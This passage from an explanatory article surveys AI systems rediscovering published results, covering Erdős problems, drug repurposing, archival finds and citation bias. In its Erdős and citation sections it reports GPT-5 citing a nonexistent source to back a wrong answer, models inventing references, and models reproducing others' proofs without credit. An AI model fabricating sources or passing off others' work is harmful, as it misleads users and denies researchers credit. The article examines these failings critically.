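| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, often because the question was open-ended. Of the remaining 200, 137 had fundamental flaws. The 13 successes are 6.5% of the graded answers and less than 2% of the problems. Aletheia may have found slightly more, since most of the first-round checkers were not experts in the relevant areas and worked quickly.

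Fifty answers were valid proofs but did not address the intended problem. Many mathematical terms have more than one accepted meaning, and Aletheia did not have the conventions used on Bloom's site, so it often chose a meaning that made the problem trivial. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition. Aletheia correctly solved #75, a nontrivial problem, as stated, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated it in the paper the website quoted.

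The hardest part of the project was finding out whether the correct solutions were new. At one point, Feng and colleagues counted nine that seemed new. The count was down to five by the time they posted the paper. It fell to four in the version of 5 February 2026 because Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to the website, had recognised the solution to part of #935. He had posted the same construction in November 2025, in a comment on a nearly identical question under #367. None of these reductions happened because a proof turned out to be wrong.

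For five of the other nine, Aletheia had found a solution in the literature. One of them, #333, follows immediately from a theorem that Erdős had published with Donald Newman in 1977, before he asked the question. A solution to #333 had briefly attracted attention on social media as a new result by another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro. For the remaining four, including #935, Aletheia had produced its own argument and people later found an earlier one. Its solution to #397 was essentially the same as a question from a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

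The four solutions that still appear to be new are modest. Two solve only part of a problem, and #652 follows directly from a published theorem. The team considered only #1051, about whether certain infinite sums are irrational, slightly non-trivial, and mathematicians working with AI later extended that solution into a research paper. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had already found all the apparently new solutions but had not considered them worth publishing. They conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

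### Subconscious plagiarism

Some of Aletheia's rediscoveries may be subconscious plagiarism. Feng and colleagues searched its logs to make sure it had not opened the earlier solutions, but the underlying model could still have learned them during training.

Dates can sometimes help establish whether a model found a result itself or took it from existing work. Van Doorn posted his comment after the model's training cut-off, and Aletheia never opened the page, according to the logs, so it almost certainly found the construction independently.

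The case of #1089 looks worse. Erdős asked how many points in a space of many dimensions are needed to guarantee at least a given number of different distances between them. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered the question in a side remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia never opened that paper, but it repeatedly mentioned the sequel, which has almost the same title and authors, in its reasoning. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely subconscious plagiarism.

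A similar thing happened to two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan. Their problem was about error-correcting codes, but it can be stated with points and lines. A line joins every pair of n points, and a "check" is any collection of these lines. A check catches a group of points if it contains an odd number of the lines between them. The goal is to catch every group of two or more points with as few checks as possible.

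With three points, one check containing all three lines is enough, because each pair has one line and the whole group has three. With four points, the check containing all six lines misses the whole group, because six is even, and one needs two checks. A simple argument shows that n checks are always enough. GPT-5 at first answered that many fewer than n would not be enough, and cited a nonexistent online answer as support. After Guruswami and Gopalan objected, it gave an elegant proof that one needs at least n/2 checks, rounded down. They then found a way to use exactly that many, without GPT-5.

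Guruswami and Gopalan were excited to have settled a question that had interested them for years, but then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof as GPT-5's nearly three years earlier. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that the model had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. When Guruswami and Gopalan later asked GPT-5 Pro about the question, it named Alon's paper. Asking a fresh copy of a model for earlier sources is therefore an easy precaution, though in this case they already knew there was a paper to find.

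Proof checkers don't solve this problem. A program such as Lean checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If GPT-5 had written its proof in Lean, the program would have accepted it whether the idea came from GPT-5 or from Alon. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about novelty and adds that a checked proof may not address the intended question. Lean would also have accepted Aletheia's 50 valid but irrelevant answers if someone had formalised the questions in the same mistaken way.

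Plagiarism of this kind deprives earlier researchers of credit, which has also caused disputes over AI findings in biology. It also misleads people about what AI can do and takes up their time. Feng and colleagues note that people who claim AI speeds up science rarely count the hours spent looking for earlier versions of its results.

### What a failed search shows

After the GPT-5 search, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began to note on the website when a language model had looked for a solution to a problem and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call such a note a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in the published literature. Its reliability depends on how often these searches miss existing solutions.

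The Aletheia study gives a rough idea of what share of existing solutions GPT-5 found. The study found solutions in the literature to five problems, including #333, #591, #705 and #992. Judging by their numbers, these four were probably already in the database when Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to search for solutions to every open problem, but they are not among the ten it found. If GPT-5 missed only these four, it found ten of 14, or about 71%. It probably missed others, so the true rate was lower.

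Suppose that there is a probability p that the literature contains a solution, and that a search finds an existing solution with probability s. After a failed search, the probability that there is a solution somewhere is

$$\frac{p\,(1-s)}{1-p\,s}.$$

With s = 0.7 and p = 0.2, this is 0.06/0.86, or about 7%, which is useful to know when deciding whether to spend a few months on a problem. But if a model has just solved the problem with a short, standard argument, p is much higher. With p = 0.7, the probability that an earlier solution exists after a failed search is still 0.21/0.51, or about 41%.

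Repeating the search helps less than the formula suggests, since similar models tend to miss the same things. A claim that a solution is new therefore needs checking by specialists in the area, and even they may miss something. The count in the Aletheia study fell once when the team showed its solutions to outside experts, and again after the solutions became public.

### Problems that AI has solved since

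Since then, the number of open problems in the database has fallen a good deal. The tracking website *Erdős problems in the AI era* lists 576 of 1,221 problems as resolved (47.2%), up from 35.5% in its first snapshot. These figures don't measure how much AI has discovered, because they combine new solutions with old ones found in the literature, and include work by people as well as models.

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, tried to separate looking up a solution from working one out. They gave seven AI models 40 mathematical problems that had been solved during 2026, and allowed three hours for each attempt. The best model solved 27 problems with internet access, while no model solved more than seven without it. Models with internet access succeeded in 181 attempts overall, and in 167 of those the model had opened a page with a published solution. For example, all 28 attempts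 at Erdős problem #152 without access to current web pages failed, while 11 of the 14 attempts with access succeeded, each after the model had opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to a proof.

These numbers are only a rough measure of search ability. A success required a complete proof in Lean, so a model that found the right paper but couldn't translate its argument still failed. The low scores without internet access may also understate what AI can solve, since three hours is a short time for a research problem. Yao and colleagues also collected 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. For 55 of them, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics.

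Bloom used to object to treating his database as a measure of AI progress, partly because many of the problems that AI solved were forgotten ones that needed only small changes to known techniques. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), he makes an exception for the solutions to problems #90, #146 and #183, calling them a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research. All three problems were famous, and mathematicians had written numerous papers about them. Problem #90 is the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an AI had disproved it.

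For a controlled test, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the problems still open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, where a solution by a person would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. They had no internet access, only a copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more.

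Nobody had published a solution to any of these five, so the model can't simply have repeated one. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of the conjectures, #74, in all six attempts, and on a first reading Adamczewski and Bloom found three different arguments, which is some further evidence against recall. They caution that a solution to an open problem may consist mostly of known ideas, and that experts need time to judge how much of it is new.

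One of the five is #1, which Erdős described as perhaps his first serious problem. It dates from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers, the largest of which is N, where no two different selections from the set have the same sum. The powers of two have this property. In {1, 2, 4, 8}, n is 4 and N is 8, which is half of 2⁴. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a slightly smaller N, at 7/16 of 2⁴. Erdős conjectured that N can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

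Before 2026, the best known sets brought N down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough. It built the sets from a sequence of matrices, and Lean has checked the proof. The proof doesn't establish how large the sets must be, but Bloom, who has rewritten the argument in terms of lattices, thinks a little more work would probably determine this.

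## What has AI recovered in medicine, biology and historical archives?

If an AI system suggests an old drug for a new disease, researchers have to test the idea on cells, then usually on animals, then on patients, whereas a mathematician can check an old proof at a desk. Most of the suggestions so far have reached only cell tests. The cases also differ in how much of the answer was already in print.

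### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of research agents built on the company's Gemini models. The user describes a problem in ordinary language, and the agents search the web and scientific databases for material. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes how they divide the work. One agent proposes hypotheses, another criticises them as a peer reviewer would, and another combines and rewrites the best ones. A ranking agent stages debates between pairs of hypotheses and rates each one with a version of the Elo system from chess. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating R_A should beat one with rating R_B with probability

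$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another beats it about 76% of the time. The ratings depend on which hypotheses a language model selects as more convincing, so a highly rated hypothesis still needs to be tested by experiment.

Co-Scientist's best-known result came in 2024, from a question about how stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs spread among bacteria. cf-PICIs occur in more than 200 species of bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel between bacteria in particles that resemble phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head full of DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A given tail usually fits only certain bacteria, and nobody had published an explanation of how cf-PICIs reached so many species.

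José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had found how cf-PICIs get into different species but had not yet published the answer. A cf-PICI builds its own head and attaches it to a tail from a phage. It can use tails from phages that infect different species, so it can enter those species too. The team later reported the experiments in *Cell* (He, Patkowski et al., 2025).

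According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the Imperial team gave Co-Scientist the research question, their introduction and their list of references. Within two days, the system returned five ranked explanations, and the top one matched the team's result. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had seen his unpublished work, and Google said it had not.

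A key piece of the answer from Google's AI co-scientist had been public since January 2023, when *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, by Penadés's team, reported that cf-PICIs make their own heads and need only tails from phages. Michael Le Page reported in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (New Scientist, 2025) that the system had been given this paper. Penadés told him, "Everything was already published, but in different bits." The popular version of the story appears in the title of Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, which leaves out the earlier work.

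This looks much like the reasoning that connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. Published work had shown that cf-PICIs depend on phage tails and that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter. Together, these findings suggest that a cf-PICI able to use several kinds of tail could enter several kinds of bacteria. Co-Scientist made that connection and ranked it above its other ideas. It did not show that the idea was correct, but the team had already done so in the laboratory.

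Comparing ten years with two days is therefore misleading. The Imperial researchers' work included discovering these elements and doing the experiments. They told Live Science that Co-Scientist would have given them the hypothesis years earlier, but that they would still have needed to test it. The prompt may also have helped Co-Scientist, since researchers who know the answer tend to write an introduction that leads towards it.

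The case also covers only one question. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) assessed all five top hypotheses in a companion paper, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, and found that some of the others opened new lines of work in their laboratories. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into something new. She was more concerned that Google had disclosed few technical details and that other scientists could not easily repeat the study without working with the company.

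### Old drugs for new diseases

Drug repurposing means finding new uses for existing drugs. It suits AI because findings about a drug's effects on the body are often scattered across papers on several unrelated diseases. Repurposing can also save time, since doctors already know much about the drug's safety.

*Nature* published papers on two such systems, Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, in May 2026. Google's researchers asked Co-Scientist for drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. They separated its suggestions into drugs that already had some laboratory evidence against the disease, such as binimetinib, and candidates they considered completely new, such as the experimental compound KIRA6. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that some of the suggested treatments looked promising in cancer cells grown in the laboratory but would need rigorous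 further testing.

Gary Peltz of Stanford University compared Co-Scientist's choices of drugs for liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis, with his own. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that he picked two drugs from his reading and experience, while Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted cell regeneration.

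The comparison is too small to show that Co-Scientist chooses better. If chance alone had determined which two of the five drugs succeeded, both would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. The choices may not have been new, either. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told Le Page that the drugs Co-Scientist had identified for liver fibrosis were all well established as antifibrotic. If so, the system helped Peltz by finding evidence that he had missed or given too little weight.

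Robin is a system from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how it looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In the eye, a layer of cells called the retinal pigment epithelium swallows and digests worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells in front of it, a process called phagocytosis. Robin searched the literature and proposed that a drug that increased phagocytosis might help.

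Robin then worked in a loop with the people in the laboratory:

1. It ranked candidate drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them on cells. Robin's analysis of the data picked out Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK.
2. It suggested measuring which genes the compound affected. The researchers did so, and Robin found increased activity in ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of the cell.
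3. It proposed a second set of drugs based on the first results. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors already use in eye drops for glaucoma.

HyperAI's *Robin Integrates 550 Papers in 30 min, Closing the AI‑Driven Research Loop* describes reading that would take a person almost 14 working weeks at an hour per paper. Laboratory work still limited the speed of the whole loop, because people had to carry out every experiment.

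The *Nature* version adds tests on cells taken from human retinas and a second idea, that an experimental drug called KL001 may increase phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm. It reports no trials in patients. According to the paper, the treatments still need further preclinical tests and clinical trials. To preserve a patient's sight, a drug that makes cells in a dish swallow more debris would also have to reach the right cells in the body at a safe dose, and poor phagocytosis would have to be an important cause of the disease rather than a result of it.

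Much of the reasoning behind ripasudil was also in print before Robin. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, screened drugs for their ability to increase phagocytosis in retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) cells. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, also from 2020, tested ripasudil on the same type of cell and noted that their inflammation could contribute to macular degeneration. Zandi and colleagues (2015), in *ROCK-Isoform-Specific Polarization of Macrophages Associated with Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, used a ROCK inhibitor to reduce abnormal blood vessel growth in the eyes of mice. Such growth is a feature of the wet form of the disease, so their result doesn't carry over directly to the dry form.

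FutureHouse claims that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, which is narrower than claiming to have discovered the drug class. None of these three papers clearly contradicts its claim. Once Y-27632 had worked, though, trying a ROCK inhibitor already used as an eye drop was a fairly short step. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers accepted that it was not a bold leap. One of them, Andrew White, said that people could debate how obvious it was, but that what mattered was helping patients.

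### Results in patients

David Fajgenbaum, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has Castleman disease, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the body's own organs. By studying his own blood samples, he found a drug that doctors normally gave to kidney transplant patients, and he has been in remission on it for years. He later co-founded Every Cure, a non-profit that uses AI to score existing drugs against known diseases. With roughly 4,000 drugs and 18,000 diseases, there are about 72 million pairs to score.

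In a February 2025 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Fajgenbaum and his colleagues described one of the first patients to benefit from this kind of search. The patient had a severe form of Castleman disease and was about to enter hospice care. A machine learning model had ranked about 4,000 drugs for the disease and put adalimumab, an arthritis drug, at the top. Adalimumab blocks TNF, a molecule that promotes inflammation. The patient took the drug and had been in remission for almost two years when the report appeared.

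The New York Times reported another case the following month. Joseph Coates, a 37-year-old with a rare blood disorder called POEMS syndrome, was too ill for the stem cell transplant that might have saved him. Fajgenbaum suggested an AI-generated combination of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids. Coates began to respond within a week, had the transplant about four months later, and went into remission.

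These are much better outcomes than a change in cultured cells, and both patients had run out of good options. But two recoveries do not give a success rate. That would require following everyone who took a drug based on a model's prediction, including those who did not improve, and doctors are more likely to write up the patients who recover. Coates also had a transplant, so it is hard to say how much of his long-term remission is due to the drugs, although he probably could not have had the transplant without them.

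Every Cure has also taken up a treatment that has already been tested in a large trial. *Effect of Peritumoral Infiltration of Local Anesthetic Before Surgery on Survival in Early Breast Cancer* (Badwe and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 1,600 women in India to have surgery with or without an injection of lidocaine around the tumour just before it. After five years, 90.1% of the women who had the injection were alive, compared with 86.4% of those who did not. If the difference is real, the injection prevents about one death for every 27 women treated. Lidocaine is a cheap local anaesthetic, so no company has much reason to promote it. The treatment still lacks a second trial and few doctors have heard of it, but an AI system can help only with finding it.

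### Forgotten warnings

A search for overlooked benefits can also turn up overlooked harms. Warnings deserve separate attention because people can often act on them quickly. A new use for a drug may need years of trials, but a doctor who learns that two drugs interact badly can usually prescribe a different one the same day.

Missing a warning in published research can lead to many deaths. For several decades, many experts advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert and colleagues (2005) took the studies in order of publication and calculated what a careful reviewer could have known at each date. By 1970, two studies together showed that babies who slept on their fronts had about three times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs. Campaigns to change the advice began only around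 1990. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that an earlier review might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

This review did not use AI. The 1970 evidence was also weaker than it looks in hindsight, with a margin of error that ran from almost no increase in risk to a sevenfold increase, but it would have justified further research and at least some doubt about the advice. In 1970, somebody would have had to think of the question and collect the papers by hand. Today, a research agent could repeat a review like this every month for thousands of common practices, and alert a person when the results began to suggest harm.

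In *Literature Based Drug Interaction Prediction with Clinical Assessment Using Electronic Medical Records*, Duke and colleagues (2012) showed how software could find warnings of drug interactions. A family of liver enzymes breaks down many drugs. If drug A blocks the enzyme that breaks down drug B, then B can build up in the body. The facts about A and B are often in different papers, so the interaction can be undiscovered public knowledge.

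The researchers mined reports of laboratory experiments for drugs that blocked these enzymes and drugs that depended on them, which gave 13,197 possible interactions. In the medical records of more than 800,000 patients, they found people who had taken 3,670 of those pairs. They then checked whether muscle damage, a known side effect of several common drugs, was more frequent than expected from adding the risks of the two drugs taken separately.

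Five pairs stood out. One was loratadine, a hay fever drug, and simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Patients taking both had 1.69 times the expected risk. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with 3,670 pairs tested, because each of the five had a p-value below one in a million. At that threshold, so many tests would produce about 0.004 false alarms on average. A more serious worry is that patients who take both drugs may differ from other patients, for example by being older or having more illnesses. Medical records can support a warning, but they cannot rule out such differences as a controlled experiment could.

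A false warning harms patients if it frightens them away from a drug they need. Of the 13,197 interactions predicted from the literature, only five passed the test for this side effect, although others may cause different problems or none that the records could show. Systems that look for warnings therefore need a second source of evidence. The literature also often lacks the studies that would help most. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the *Nature* papers on Co-Scientist and Robin both call for better access to negative and unpublished results.

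### Ships' journals and coded messages

Historical archives contain a great deal of material that few people have read since it was written. Most of it was never published, so it is not strictly neglected literature, but once an archive puts transcriptions online the problem is similar, because the text is public and hardly anyone knows what is in it.

The historian Benjamin Breen used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 to search the records of the Dutch East India Company for accounts of exotic animals, a subject he had studied before. The GLOBALISE project has transcribed these handwritten records, which fill millions of pages, so that anyone can search them. According to Breen's *Using Opus 5.5 to discover a new eyewitness record of the dodo* (2026), the model found a ship's journal from 1615 in which sailors on Mauritius "caught many tortoises, dodos". Múlt-kor's *Kihalt madarak vadászatának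 nyomait találta meg a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) gives the date as April and identifies the captain as Isbrant Cornelisz van Petten.

The dodo was extinct by the end of the seventeenth century, and every eyewitness account helps to establish when people hunted it. Breen says the record appears to be "previously-unnoticed." GLOBALISE had already done the hardest part by making the handwriting searchable. The model added a search by meaning, which helps because a word in Dutch of that period may have several spellings. Anyone who reads old Dutch can check that the page mentions dodos, without the experiments a drug would need.

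Breen's post inspired Jesse Waites, a software engineer with no training in history, to try the same thing. In *I Pointed AI at 400 Years of Historical Archives* (2026), he reports finding a forgotten meteorite, three lost rhinoceroses and several unrecorded volcanic eruptions within about a week of reading Breen. It is easy to confirm that a journal describes smoke over an island, but it takes a specialist to judge whether the smoke came from an eruption and whether volcanologists already knew of it.

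A week earlier, in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), Breen had argued that current models suit historical problems that experts have already identified, that have sources online, and that have a clear way to tell whether an answer is right. Codebreaking and tracing a text through its translations both meet these conditions. Breen used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to identify a French alchemical text as the source of a passage that Isaac Newton had translated into Latin. As far as he could tell, nobody had identified the source before.

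GPT-6 Astra also broke a German army Enigma message from July 1941 that earlier attempts had failed to break. The decisive step seems to have been a literature search, in which the model apparently found a note and identified it as relevant. Frode Weierud, a historian of cryptography, had put the note on his website in July 2026. It described collections of wartime radio messages in the German federal archive. Some were in plain text, and many were identical to messages on Weierud's own list. This was useful because a message is far easier to break when the codebreaker can guess what it says.

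Weierud could confirm that the archive references in the model's output were correct, but he could not work out where the model had obtained the files, which were not on his website. The output mentioned a private collection that he could not identify. The decryption can be checked without knowing the source, because a wrong key would produce nonsense. Most historical claims have no such test, and a historian who cannot trace a document has little reason to believe a model's account of it.

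### The Maya site

A find can be real without being new. In November 2026, Pietro Miotti, an AI researcher at Google, announced that his AI agents had found an unreported Maya site in Mexico. They had analysed data from lidar, which uses laser pulses from an aircraft to map the ground beneath trees. Miotti, who says he is not an archaeologist, wrote that he went from the idea to an official reply from the Mexican government in less than 72 hours. The site was not in the government's database, and technology websites reported the story.

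Archaeologists soon corrected the claim. *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the archaeologist Sarah Parcak, who pointed out that Francisco Estrada-Belli of Tulane University had already published the site. His team's 2025 paper used NASA lidar data covering 95,000 square kilometres to estimate the size of the ancient Maya population. Miotti accepted the correction and said his agents had missed the earlier work in their literature review.

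As with the Erdős problems, people assumed that what was missing from one database was unknown to everyone. Miotti tried to check by having his agents search the literature and by contacting the authorities. But a regional population study may show a particular site only on a map or in a data file, where a text search would not find it. A short email to an archaeologist who works on Maya lidar would probably have established whether the site was already known before the announcement.

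The agents correctly recognised a Maya site in raw data, which is useful, but machine learning has long been a standard tool for analysing such data. Anise Strong, a historian of ancient Rome, complained that the publicity took credit away from the experts.

### The CRISPR-like enzymes

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of about 950 Claude agents had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. The agents had spent 21 hours searching databases of DNA sequences. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

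Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as work he and his colleagues had not yet published. They had also been discussing that work with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story.

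This is a boundary case for neglected findings because no paper had reported the Copenhagen result, so the agents could not have found it by searching the literature. The dispute is about whether the result reached them in some other way.

Anthropic says it did not. The company told the Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them. Independent discovery is also quite plausible, because DNA databases are open to everyone and two groups searching the same data for systems resembling CRISPR may well find the same one.

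Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than the company suggested. If scientists at Anthropic chose where to look, the find could still be independent of Copenhagen, but it would be less impressive as a discovery by AI. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes a related objection to AI companies presenting their systems as discoverers in their own right. Critics see new knowledge as the product of many people working together with a growing set of tools.

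Outsiders cannot settle the matter from public information. Subconscious plagiarism would require the Copenhagen work to have been in Claude's training data, which only Anthropic can check. To find out how much people guided the search, an independent reviewer would need the instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents and a complete record of the run. Dated notes from Copenhagen could show who had the result first, but not whether the agents found it independently.

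As in the Co-Scientist test, an AI system produced a result that matched a university laboratory's unpublished work, and a scientist wondered whether the company had seen that work. Penadés had chosen to test the system on his own result, so the match counted as a success and his team kept the credit. The Copenhagen researchers had not agreed to a test, and they learned of the match after a company had announced the finding as its own.

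## Do AI tools lead readers to obscure work or back to famous work?

The people who recovered old Erdős solutions and a forgotten record of the dodo were looking for something obscure. Most people who ask an AI system about the literature just want good references, and studies of what they get seem to conflict. Language models that supply references from memory favour famous papers. But scientists who began using AI tools in 2023 and 2024 seem to have read and cited slightly lesser-known work than before.

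### References from memory

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the references that models choose with those that human authors chose. They took 1,746 papers from three leading 2025 conferences on language processing, removed one citing sentence at a time, and asked six models to write a replacement that cited the same number of works. They gave the models the sentences on either side, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year, but did not let them search. The papers came out after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised the missing references.

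The models chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the authors' choices, depending on the model. These figures are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few extreme cases. If a model's choices have four times as many citations as the author's in one paper and the same number in another, the geometric mean is √(4 × 1) = 2.

The comparison leaves out references that the researchers could not match to a database, which were 18% of the best model's references and 60% of the worst's. In a sample of these from two of the models, most had garbled titles or did not exist. The human reference lists are also an imperfect standard. Authors cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7–10% of cases, while no model did so in more than 1.6%. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the difference between human and AI reference lists to authors citing people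 they know. Some of the less-cited works in the human lists may be there for that reason, rather than because the authors searched more thoroughly.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references on about 100 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, again without search. The references Naser could verify had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, compared with typical medians of 50 to 100 in these fields. However, the prompts asked for either "the most important and influential papers" or the most significant recent advances, and a librarian given the same request would also have recommended famous papers.

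Between 77% and 92% of the verified references were open access, compared with 50–55% of papers in general, even though the prompts did not ask for open-access papers. This is probably because models learn from more open-access papers than paywalled ones. The two models that invented the fewest references also had the largest open-access shares, which fits this explanation. But famous papers may be open access more often than others, so a bias toward open-access papers is hard to separate from a bias toward famous ones.

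In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) found that GPT-4.1 reproduces references to highly cited papers more accurately, which helps explain why recall favours famous work. Niimi asked the model for "recent academic papers" on 20 computer science topics, without asking for important ones, and the median citation count was still 818. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. Niimi scored each real reference on its similarity to the true record, with 1 as a perfect match. The score rose by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations. Accuracy began to improve at around 90 citations, and at about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word.

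A sample of 100 is too small to estimate these thresholds precisely, but the explanation is plausible. A famous paper's title and author names appear in thousands of reference lists, while an obscure paper's may appear only once. A model may therefore have learned something from the obscure paper without being able to name it.

### Less criticism

The models in the missing-citation test also changed the tone of the sentences. Liu and colleagues used another language model to label each citation as supporting a claim, disagreeing or contrasting with other work, or only mentioning it. Contrasting citations made up 19% of the total in the human sentences and 11–17% in the models' replacements. When the human author had been critical, the models' versions were critical only 35–51% of the time.

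One paper, for example, originally cited evidence that language models fail to use an understanding of other people's minds when making decisions. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a paper suggesting that such an understanding may have emerged in language models, which would give readers nearly the opposite impression.

The labelling model might have mislabelled AI writing as friendlier than it is, so three people labelled a small sample. By their majority vote, 26% of the human sentences were critical, compared with 18% of GPT-5.1's. In a sample where a third of the human citations were critical, about 10% of GPT-5.1's were, with or without live web search.

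A paper that disputes a famous result is often less well known than the result. Works that human authors cited critically averaged 322 citations, compared with 583 for works they cited in support. If a model favors highly cited work, a reader who relies on its references may miss these objections as well as other less famous papers.

A test in meteorology found a similar problem. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes how five AI tools searched for 102 articles about the Spanish plume, a flow of warm air from Spain that can cause thunderstorms further north. Experts then judged the reviews the tools wrote. The tools overstated how much the articles agreed. One also repeated several articles' account of the plume, even though it contradicted the term's original definition.

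### What people read and cite

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that AI broadens reading. The researchers analysed 246 million views and downloads of papers on arXiv, a free online archive used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Because the records show which search engine sent each reader, they could compare readers who came from Bing before and after February 2023, when Microsoft added a chat system based on GPT-4 to that search engine.

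Readers who came from Google served as a control, because reading habits could have changed for other reasons. If visits to books had risen by 39% among readers from Bing and by 10% among readers from Google, for example, the estimated effect would be 1.39/1.10, an increase of about 26%. The actual estimate for books was 26.3%. Readers from Bing also moved towards papers with fewer citations, and the median age of the papers they opened fell by 0.18 years, or about two months.

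Kusumegi and colleagues also examined 101.6 million citations in papers from the archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They looked for signs of AI writing in abstracts and compared authors before and after the first sign. Authors who had started using AI were 11.9% more likely to cite books, although the effect was not statistically significant in SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. The works they cited were on average 0.379 years newer and had 2.34% lower citation impact.

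The changes are small, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. People who adopt AI early may differ from those who do not. Signs of AI use in an abstract do not show that AI chose the references, since many people use it only to improve their English. The Bing comparison avoids this problem but includes people who used ordinary search and ignored the chat. The data also end in June 2024, before research agents that run long searches were available.

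A later analysis, *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), also finds that papers written with AI help cite work on a wider range of topics than other papers from the same period. They cite more references too, but the analysis warns that some of the extra ones may be only weakly related to the argument. A longer reference list is therefore not good evidence that the author found more useful work.

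### What scientists study

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Kusumegi and colleagues. It analysed 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and reported that AI reduces the range of topics studied by 4.63%.

They used a program to turn each paper's title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar topics lie close together. They then took samples of papers that used AI and papers that did not, and measured how far each sample spread out from its centre:

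$$KE = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

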